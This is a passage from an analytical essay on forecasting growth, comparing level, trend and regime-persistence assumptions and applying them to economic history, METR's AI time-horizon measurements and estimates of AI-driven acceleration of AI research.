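Here k is the growth rate when y is far below the ceiling. The growth rate is still 99% of k when y is at 1% of the ceiling, and 90% of k when y is at 10%. Early data therefore look almost the same whether the ceiling is ten or a hundred times the present level.

Even when growth will eventually saturate, the trend forecast can be more accurate than the no-change forecast for years. Suppose k is 0.3 and a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling. Ten years later it will have grown about tenfold, compared with seventeenfold under the trend forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the trend forecast stays closer to the actual level than the no-change forecast for about 21 years, even though yearly additions start to shrink after ten. For a technology already at half its ceiling, the trend forecast is closer for about eight years.

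Fitting an S-curve to the data is an alternative to either forecast, but early fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 noisy S-curves with a known ceiling and tried to recover it from the early part of each. With data up to 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was about 40% of the true value using one method and 70% using another. The second method's estimates also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The underestimates persisted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. Forecasters who fit S-curves early will therefore tend to predict a slowdown too soon.

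Data from older technologies can help forecasters. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar shapes. When they used this similarity to make forecasts from past dates, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead and for technologies at only 5% of their eventual level. But every technology in the set had become established, so the result may not apply to one that could still fail. The uncertainty also remains large for a technology that shows little sign of slowing. Their 90% range for solar output in 2050 is 18 to 290 PWh.

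Steinhardt tried to guess when two trends would end. In early 2022 he guessed that Tesla's revenue would continue to grow by about 50% a year for another five years. Tesla's annual reports show that this rate lasted about one more year. Revenue rose by 51% in 2022, from $53.8 billion to $81.5 billion, then by 19% in 2023 and 1% in 2024, when it reached $97.7 billion. Extending 50% growth from 2021 would have given about $182 billion for 2024, too high by a factor of 1.9. Assuming no change from 2021 revenue would have given a forecast too low by a factor of 1.8. The two errors are almost equal because average growth from 2021 to 2024, on a logarithmic scale, was about half the earlier rate.

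Steinhardt also guessed how long growth in *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, would continue at its recent rate. In the largest experiments, it had grown about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018. He estimated that this could continue for at most six or seven years before a single experiment would use up the world's current hardware budget, and guessed that it would last another four.

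The tenfold pace had probably already ended. A later footnote in his notes compares two record-holding language models, Megatron-Turing NLG at 1.35 × 10^24 operations and Google's PaLM at 2.53 × 10^24, and suggests growth of about twofold a year. But their developers announced them only about six months apart, which would imply growth of 3.5 times a year, and two models are too few to measure a rate reliably. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024), an Epoch AI analysis of a much larger set of models, estimated growth of four to five times a year since 2010. Over four years, that multiplies compute by 256 to 625, compared with 10,000 at the tenfold rate.

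The hard limits Steinhardt calculated were poor predictors of when growth would slow. Tesla's growth stalled when its revenue was well under 1% of the US economy, and the growth of compute slowed long before anyone spent the world's hardware budget on one model. The slowdown in compute better fits his view that growth often continues at a slower pace instead of levelling off, in which case an S-curve has the wrong shape.

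### How people extrapolate growth

Steinhardt believes that most people underestimate how long trends last, although both of his own guesses were too long. Psychologists have found a related error, *exponential-growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend exponential series shown as numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below 10% of the correct value. The errors were larger for faster growth, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

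These experiments scored answers against the exponential formula, so anyone who expected growth to slow was marked wrong. That is reasonable for a test of arithmetic but less so for forecasting. Harvey and Reimers (2013) argue in *Trend Damping* that people's forecasts suit the series they meet in everyday life, where trends tend to weaken.

The main alternative explanation is that people start from the last value and don't adjust far enough. But Harvey and Reimers found that people overshot when a trend was shallow or already slowing, which this can't explain. In their earlier experiments, the other series people had seen also influenced their forecasts, so Harvey and Reimers ran a final experiment in which each person made only one forecast. People still undershot and overshot in the same pattern.

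This is a plausible defence of the habit, and the M-competition results support it for monthly and quarterly data, but much less for annual data. The technology costs that Farmer and Lafond studied also stayed close to their trends for about a decade. The habit causes the largest errors when fast growth continues. If a quantity doubles every year for ten years, it grows 1,024-fold, but someone who damps the trend with a φ of 0.9 will forecast about 58-fold growth.

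## Assuming the underlying causes stay the same

Regime persistence can contradict trend persistence, because stable causal relations don't have to produce a stable growth rate. In a common economic model of research, for example, the same equation can produce steady, slowing or accelerating growth.

### One equation, three growth paths

The model goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its simplest form:

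g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its yearly growth rate, L is the amount of research effort, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is less than 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If λ is 1 and β is 2, researchers need four times as much effort to keep the same growth rate after technology doubles.

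Taking logarithms shows how g changes over time:

percentage change in g = λ × (growth of L) − β × g

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate, n. The growth rate g then stops changing when λn equals βg, so it settles at λn/β. With λ = 1, n = 4% and β = 2, that is 2% a year. If g were temporarily 3%, λn − βg would be 4% − 6% = −2%, and g would fall back towards 2%.

If research effort *stops growing*, nothing offsets the increasing difficulty of progress, so technology keeps improving but ever more slowly. Its growth rate g falls from 2% to 1% after 25 years and 0.4% after 100.

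Finally, suppose research effort *rises with technology*, in proportion to A^κ (κ is the Greek letter kappa). This could happen if better technology did more of the research. The exponents then combine:

g = constant × A^(λκ − β)

Growth accelerates if λκ is greater than β, because the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows if λκ is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones with working out when automation could accelerate growth in this way.

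The table starts each case at 2% growth, with λ = 1 and β = 2 throughout.

| Research effort | Growth after 10 years | After 25 years | After 40 years | Technology after 40 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2 |
| Stays fixed | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Rises as A | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| Rises as A² | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2 |
| Rises as A³ | 2.5% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 |

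If the trend continued, growth would be 2% in every cell of the growth columns. When effort rises in proportion to A³, technology becomes infinite after 50 years under the equation, so something the equation leaves out would have to prevent this. When effort rises in proportion to A, growth slows despite the feedback loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that a feedback loop doesn't by itself determine how fast anything grows.

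Technology (A) grows by 2% a year and research effort by 4% both in the case where effort grows by 4% a year and in the case where it rises as A², so a forecaster couldn't tell the two apart even with perfect records. They would respond differently to a shock. If a lucky discovery doubled A overnight, its growth would drop to 0.5% a year in the first case and then slowly recover. In the second, it would stay at 2% because research effort would quadruple.

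The exponents also differ between fields. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate that β is 3.1 for the US economy. If λ is 1, research effort has to grow 3.1% a year to keep technology growing 1% a year, and κ would have to exceed 3.1 for growth to accelerate.

### Does AI research continue the old regime?

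Whether AI that does research would continue the old regime or end it depends on what the forecaster counts as the regime.

The argument for continuity is that L stands for research effort from any source, human or AI. If AI systems add to that effort, L rises and the equation gives faster growth with the same δ, λ and β. Regime persistence would then predict an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues take this approach when they put numbers into their model, combining human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power used for experiments into a single measure of effort. This lets them use the record of human research to predict the effects of AI research.

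The case for a break is that the old regime included whatever determined L, as well as the equation. Jones's model takes research effort as given, and in practice that effort has depended on population, education and budgets. If better AI directly produces more research effort, the new link from A to L is a structural break. On this view, anyone who predicts an acceleration is predicting a break and should have evidence for it.

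For a given κ, both views produce the same forecast. They disagree about which forecast is the default and who has to justify departing from it. Appealing to continuity can't settle this, because each side holds something constant. The more useful questions are how large κ is and whether exponents estimated from human research also apply to AI.

The link isn't entirely new either. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Before the industrial era, better farming fed more people, who then had more ideas. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes this as a loop from ideas to output to people and back to ideas. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer meant more people. AI could restore this older pattern, since a company can turn revenue into more AI systems much faster than a country can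 turn income into more scientists. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour very effectively.

### The Lucas critique

An objection that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976 applies to using old exponents for a new situation. Economists at the time estimated relations from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that those relations partly reflected the choices people made under the old policies. If the policy changes, people choose differently, so the relations change too.

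The standard example is inflation and unemployment. For years, higher inflation tended to go with lower unemployment, so a government might have tried to create jobs by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they would build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs would disappear, because the old relation had depended on people not expecting the policy. Similarly, Engel and Wu argue that exchange-rate models now fit better because central banks changed how they behave.

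Forecasters who accept the *Lucas critique* can still assume regime persistence for relations that don't depend on people's expectations and incentives, such as physical limits, but they have reason to be more careful with relations that do.

AI research depends heavily on incentives. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that improvements in AI algorithms have mostly helped the largest training runs. Better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful, in which case progress would stall if computing power stopped growing, however much research AI did. Or researchers may have developed methods for large training runs because they expected the runs to keep getting larger. If computing power stopped growing, they would then have a reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, and progress might continue. The past data fit both explanations.

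AI companies are also changing how they do research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Their estimate of how research effort affects progress uses data from before that change.

### How much history to include

A forecaster who assumes that the current regime will last also has to decide when it began. Roodman reports that American output per head has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and that growth in the richest economies has been fairly steady since about 1870. If the regime began in the nineteenth century, there is little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. Roodman describes a conventional forecast in which world economic growth settles at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up.

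Economic growth looks much less steady over a longer history. According to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, the world economy doubled about every 900 years after the invention of agriculture, and has doubled about every 15 years since the Second World War. The economist Robin Hanson collected these figures from historians' educated guesses.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output with three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grows at a constant rate, roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. In a version that adds the modes together, all three exist from the beginning, but the faster ones start out too small to notice.

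Suppose, for example, that an economy has one sector of size 100 growing at 0.1% a year and another of size 0.001 growing at 2%. After 400 years, the fast sector is only 2% of the economy, and total growth is about 0.14%. After 800 years, it is 98% of the economy, and total growth is about 1.95%. A historian would probably call this fourteenfold rise in growth a revolution, but each sector's growth rate has stayed the same. A forecaster who knew about both sectors could have predicted the rise by assuming only that the underlying causes would stay the same.

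Hanson's growth modes suggest that a new one could appear. If it were a hundred times faster than the present one, the economy would double in about 55 days instead of 15 years. Hanson (2000) projects that the next mode will have a doubling time measured in days. This projection rests on only two past transitions, so it is weak evidence about when a third would come or how fast the economy would then grow.

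Roodman replaces the separate modes with a single curve. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his equation is:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, which is called *hyperbolic growth*. The case where research effort rises with technology has the same form, with λκ − β in place of B.

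Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doubling would take about 13 years, the one after that 9, then 6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit before about 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output.

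He doesn't expect output to become infinite. He suggests that the result might point to a very large increase, most likely caused by AI, or to a collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. The date also varies with the data, as the table shows.

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
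| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Another historian's estimates, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Adding 19 years of data to the preferred series moved the date 16 years later, because growth since 1960 has been consistently slower than the curve predicts. The median of 2022 has passed, although a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

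An earlier forecast of this kind has done worse. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population figures and predicted that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. By 2020, population growth had slowed to about 1% a year. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes the same change in the economy. The economy's doubling time had been falling in a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but the trend broke around 1960.

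Roodman replies that steady growth is also hard to explain. Economic models produce it when economists assume that one input, usually population, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per head kept growing at about the same rate. Jones's equation could account for this if a rising share of people went into research, but that share can't rise forever. So the last 150 years might be a temporary departure from a faster or slower path.

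Others doubt that the old figures are reliable enough to fit any curve to. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined several sources of data on growth before the industrial era and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, the population estimates that a classic study used for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single transition explains the rise at least as well as a long acceleration does.

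Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on a draft, accepted much of the criticism of the data. If estimates of the population in the year 1 are wrong by a factor of 1.5, they can't show whether growth sped up afterwards. But he argued that the reliable figures, which begin around 1500, do show continuous acceleration. He also pointed out that a model with three separate modes has more numbers to adjust, so a good fit is less impressive.

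Roodman made a different objection in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (B = 1), but any B above 0 eventually leads to infinite output. Roodman was still open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave "significant weight" to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

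Even the recent period might not show constant percentage growth. Philippon (2023) finds in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report in *Is Growth Additive?* that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than exponential growth. An economy that starts at 100 and adds 2 a year grows by 2% at first but only 1% after 50 years. After 20 years it reaches 140, not far below the 149 or so it would reach with constant 2% growth. The two patterns are therefore easy to confuse in a short record, though they give very different forecasts for a century.

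The long-run data are too poor to predict when growth will accelerate, and curves fitted to them have tended to predict an acceleration too early. But the data do show that growth of around 2% a year is recent. A forecaster who treats that rate as permanent is relying on a small part of economic history, and needs to explain why that part is the right one to use.

### Recognising a break

Some of these disagreements persist because structural breaks are hard to detect as they happen. Suppose growth has averaged 2% a year, varying randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the true average then rises to 3%. After k years, the average of the new growth rates has a standard error of 2/√k percentage points, so it takes 16 years for the 1-point increase to be twice the standard error. An increase to 4% would take four years, and an increase to 2.5% would take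 64.

In practice, forecasters need longer than this, because the calculation assumes that they know the old average exactly and when to start counting. If they search a record for the most likely date of a break, chance alone will make some dates look promising, so they need stronger evidence. They also have to rule out a temporary boom or slump.

Even the Industrial Revolution would have been hard to identify at the time. Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700 and compared its prediction with output in 1820. Output was higher than the model predicted, but the p-value was about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A statistician in 1820 with all of Roodman's data could not have been confident that the old pattern had ended.

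Gradual acceleration is even harder to see. In the earlier example where effort rises as A³, growth averages 2.23% over the first ten years. With the same random variation, the standard error is 0.63 points, so the record would look like ordinary 2% growth. The acceleration only becomes reasonably clear after about 25 years, halfway to the point where technology becomes infinite in the example.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of AI research. In the model, a system can enter a self-amplifying phase before anyone sees it accelerate, and rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification. Measuring the links in the self-improvement loop could therefore reveal a change earlier than watching the trend.

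### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure those links. They asked whether AI could produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

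Their calculation has three steps:

- *From research to algorithms.* They estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that they need a third as much computing power for the same capability. Research effort also roughly triples. Since steady growth equals λn/β, the ratio λ/β is about 1.
- *From algorithms to capability.* Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index.
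- *From capability to research.* Nobody has measured how much research effort one extra point adds, so they calculate how much it would need to add. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

At 15% per point, a gain of 6.5 points multiplies research effort by about 2.7, which is just enough to produce another gain of the same size. This is the condition λκ = β.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%.

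The fourfold figure is probably too high. The engineers estimated their own gains, and their work is only part of what research requires. The calculation also combines their estimated productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview with a different model's score. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the figure for those points would be about 17%, which is above the threshold.

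The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of that. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for three of them, assuming that research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | λ/β | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
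| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort grows faster than assumed, as OpenAI's spending on coding systems suggests, the threshold rises again. The calculation therefore gives some reason, though not a strong one, to think that the feedback is currently too weak. Two members of the team, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

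Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. If human effort and computing power keep growing at rate n while AI adds its own contribution, the growth rate settles at λn/(β − λκ) instead of λn/β. At 9% a point, λκ is about 56% of β, so algorithmic progress would eventually speed up to about 2.3 times its previous rate and then stay at that rate.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had so far seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. A lab that had become 50% faster could truthfully report the same. The result is also compatible with the 9% estimate, because the growth rate in the equation takes about two years to double when λ is 1 and the feedback begins all at once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that a whole field can be self-amplifying even when no single organisation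 is, if organisations share improvements.

Measures of activity have risen much faster than this. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer's daily output of accepted code rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures show how much researchers use AI, but not how much faster algorithms improve as a result. The extra code may be needlessly long or go into experiments that add little.

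METR ran a more direct test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In the contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Six AI models started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000, which would buy about a 4% improvement at the human cost. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the contest covers only a narrow part of AI research.

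Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents in research to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison is right, each new model might bring a burst of easy improvements and then run out of them. Even a self-sustaining acceleration could end this way. Suppose two parts of a training process use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's computing use to almost nothing would nearly double overall efficiency. Further improvements to it would then make little difference, and progress would depend on the other part.

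The gains might also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. AI could become very good at well-defined problems with easily checked answers, and improve its own algorithms faster and faster, while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. But their calculation leaves out another feedback loop. If more capable AI earns more money, companies can buy more computing power, which would loosen one of the main constraints on research.

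## AI forecasts worked out under each assumption

Many forecasts of AI progress start from METR's graph of the time horizons of successive models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown so quickly that the three assumptions give very different forecasts even three years ahead.

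### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and METR measures each task's length as the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

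Each AI model then attempts every task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the time the task takes a person, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The numbers a and b come from the model's results, and the 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and b is 0.7, its chance of success is 80% on a 15-minute task, 67% on a 30-minute task, 33% on a two-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

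The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has even odds on each task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

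METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curve. The trend appears only when METR plots the horizons against those dates, so Nguyen and Fithian describe the exponential growth as entirely empirical. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, adds that the method offers no causal account of how models solve problems. A regime forecast of the horizon therefore has to add causes that the method leaves out, such as computing power.

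### Three years from Claude Opus 4.5

METR (2026) estimated in January that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. METR also calculated how long the horizon had taken to double over different periods. The horizon would double about 5.6 times in three years at the slowest of these rates and 12.4 times at the fastest. The table counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

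| Assumption | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2028 | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level persistence | None | 320 minutes | Under a day |
| Trend since 2019 | 196.5 days | 255 hours | 6 weeks |
| Trend since 2023 | 130.8 days | 1,800 hours | 11 months |
| Trend since 2024 | 88.6 days | 28,000 hours | 14 years |

The level forecast is correct only if no later model beats Opus 4.5. A weaker new model can't lower the record, so unless the estimate is revised, the forecast can only be wrong by being too low.

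The highest and lowest trend forecasts differ by a factor of about 110, although both extend a constant growth rate from the same starting point. The choice between them depends on whether the growth rate changed lastingly in 2024. The longer record is the better guide if the faster growth was a temporary burst, but if the change was lasting, the older data no longer reflect the current trend.

By the time *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, developers had started training models to act as agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. The paper says this might have given a one-time boost from easy improvements, but was more likely to raise the growth rate. A damped trend, in which the growth rate falls over time, is a compromise. If the rate since 2024 fell by a fifth each year, the horizon would reach about 1,400 hours by November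 2028.

The choice of trend also affects when governments might need to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, suggests that planners should revisit their longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. If the threshold is two working weeks, the 50% horizon would reach it in January 2028 on the trend since 2019, but in November 2026 on the trend since 2024.

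Errors in the starting value affect the three-year forecast less than errors in the doubling time. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and the forecast changes in proportion, so it varies by a factor of about four. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives three-year forecasts between 6,500 and 600 hours, a factor of about 11.

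The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. From the same starting point of 320 minutes, the slower rate gives a forecast of about 5,700 hours instead of 28,000.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people took. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

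This could explain part of the fast growth since 2024. In the nine months between the releases of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes to 60, doubling roughly every 80 days, and most of that rise fell within the easy range. Over the next nine months it rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 113 days. If it kept doubling at that slower rate, it would reach 4,400 hours in November 2028. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, though, and the next estimate suggests faster growth. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours.

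### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a regime forecast based on computing power, or *compute*. Their argument has three steps:

- *From compute to horizon.* The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
- *From compute to algorithms.* Algorithms improve according to the research equation in the previous section, with compute for experiments as the only research input. After an adjustment period, their growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of that compute.
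- *From past growth to future growth.* The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments use fixed shares of all research compute, this implies that a 1% increase in effective training compute always raises the horizon by the same percentage.

The result is a simple rule:

growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. If that happened immediately after Opus 4.5, the doubling time would rise from the 196.5 days seen since 2019 to 393 days, and the horizon in November 2028 would be about 37 hours instead of 255. If compute stopped growing, the rule would give the same 320 minutes as level persistence, although the underlying research equation would still allow slow progress.

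Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

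Whitfill and colleagues also tested the link between compute and horizon within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top. They don't consider this decisive, partly because it covers only two families. They also had to estimate many of the horizons from other tests.

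A bigger problem is that the rule relies on steady past growth. If the horizon has grown about twice as fast since 2024 and compute hasn't, then c has changed, and the forecaster has to decide which value will last. Starting from the faster rate, the rule still gives a horizon of about 390 hours in November 2028 if compute growth halves, which is more than the trend since 2019 gives with no slowdown.

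The model also assumes that compute, rather than labour, limits research. This rules out the self-sustaining acceleration discussed in the previous section, which Whitfill and colleagues call a *software-only singularity*. They acknowledge this and present their forecasts as conditional on the assumption.

### S-curves fitted to the same data

Growth could also slow because current methods are nearing their limits. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on June 6, 2025, which would mean that gains in minutes per year were already shrinking. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. This comparison favours the S-curve because it was fitted to the minutes, while METR fitted its line to their logarithms.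 Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. If the curve was steepest in mid-2025, when METR's estimates for the leading models were around 100 minutes, its ceiling is about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the older set of tasks. METR had added Opus 4.5 to its graph in December 2025, so the fitted curve was already too low when Ge and colleagues published in February.

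Wagenvoort's simulated fits made the same error, and METR avoids logistic curves because early data can't pin down the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more credible model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic language models by another for *reasoning*, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. In their fit, the first curve is steepest in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. Several overlapping S-curves can look like a single exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend is predicting that breakthroughs will continue at the past rate. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible.

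### If AI speeds up its own development

In other forecasts, progress speeds up relative to the past trend. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of AI progress into months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. If that means 20 hours, the trends since 2019 and 2024 both reach it during 2026. If the past trend continued until then, the automation of research would change one of the trend's causes.

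A simple way to represent this is to make each doubling take 10% less time than the last, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the first doubling takes 196.5 days, the horizon reaches about 1,100 hours in November 2028, more than four times the steady forecast. If the first takes 88.6 days, all the doublings fit within 886 days, and the horizon becomes infinite in spring 2028. An infinite horizon is less absurd than infinite economic output, because AI could complete tasks of any length without being able to do every kind of task.

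There is now some direct evidence of acceleration. After examining research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in September that it had seen no sustained doubling due to AI.

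METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against tying AI progress to compute alone, but with two caveats. The index and the horizon are different measures, and Whitfill and colleagues' model includes compute for experiments as well as training.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warned that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

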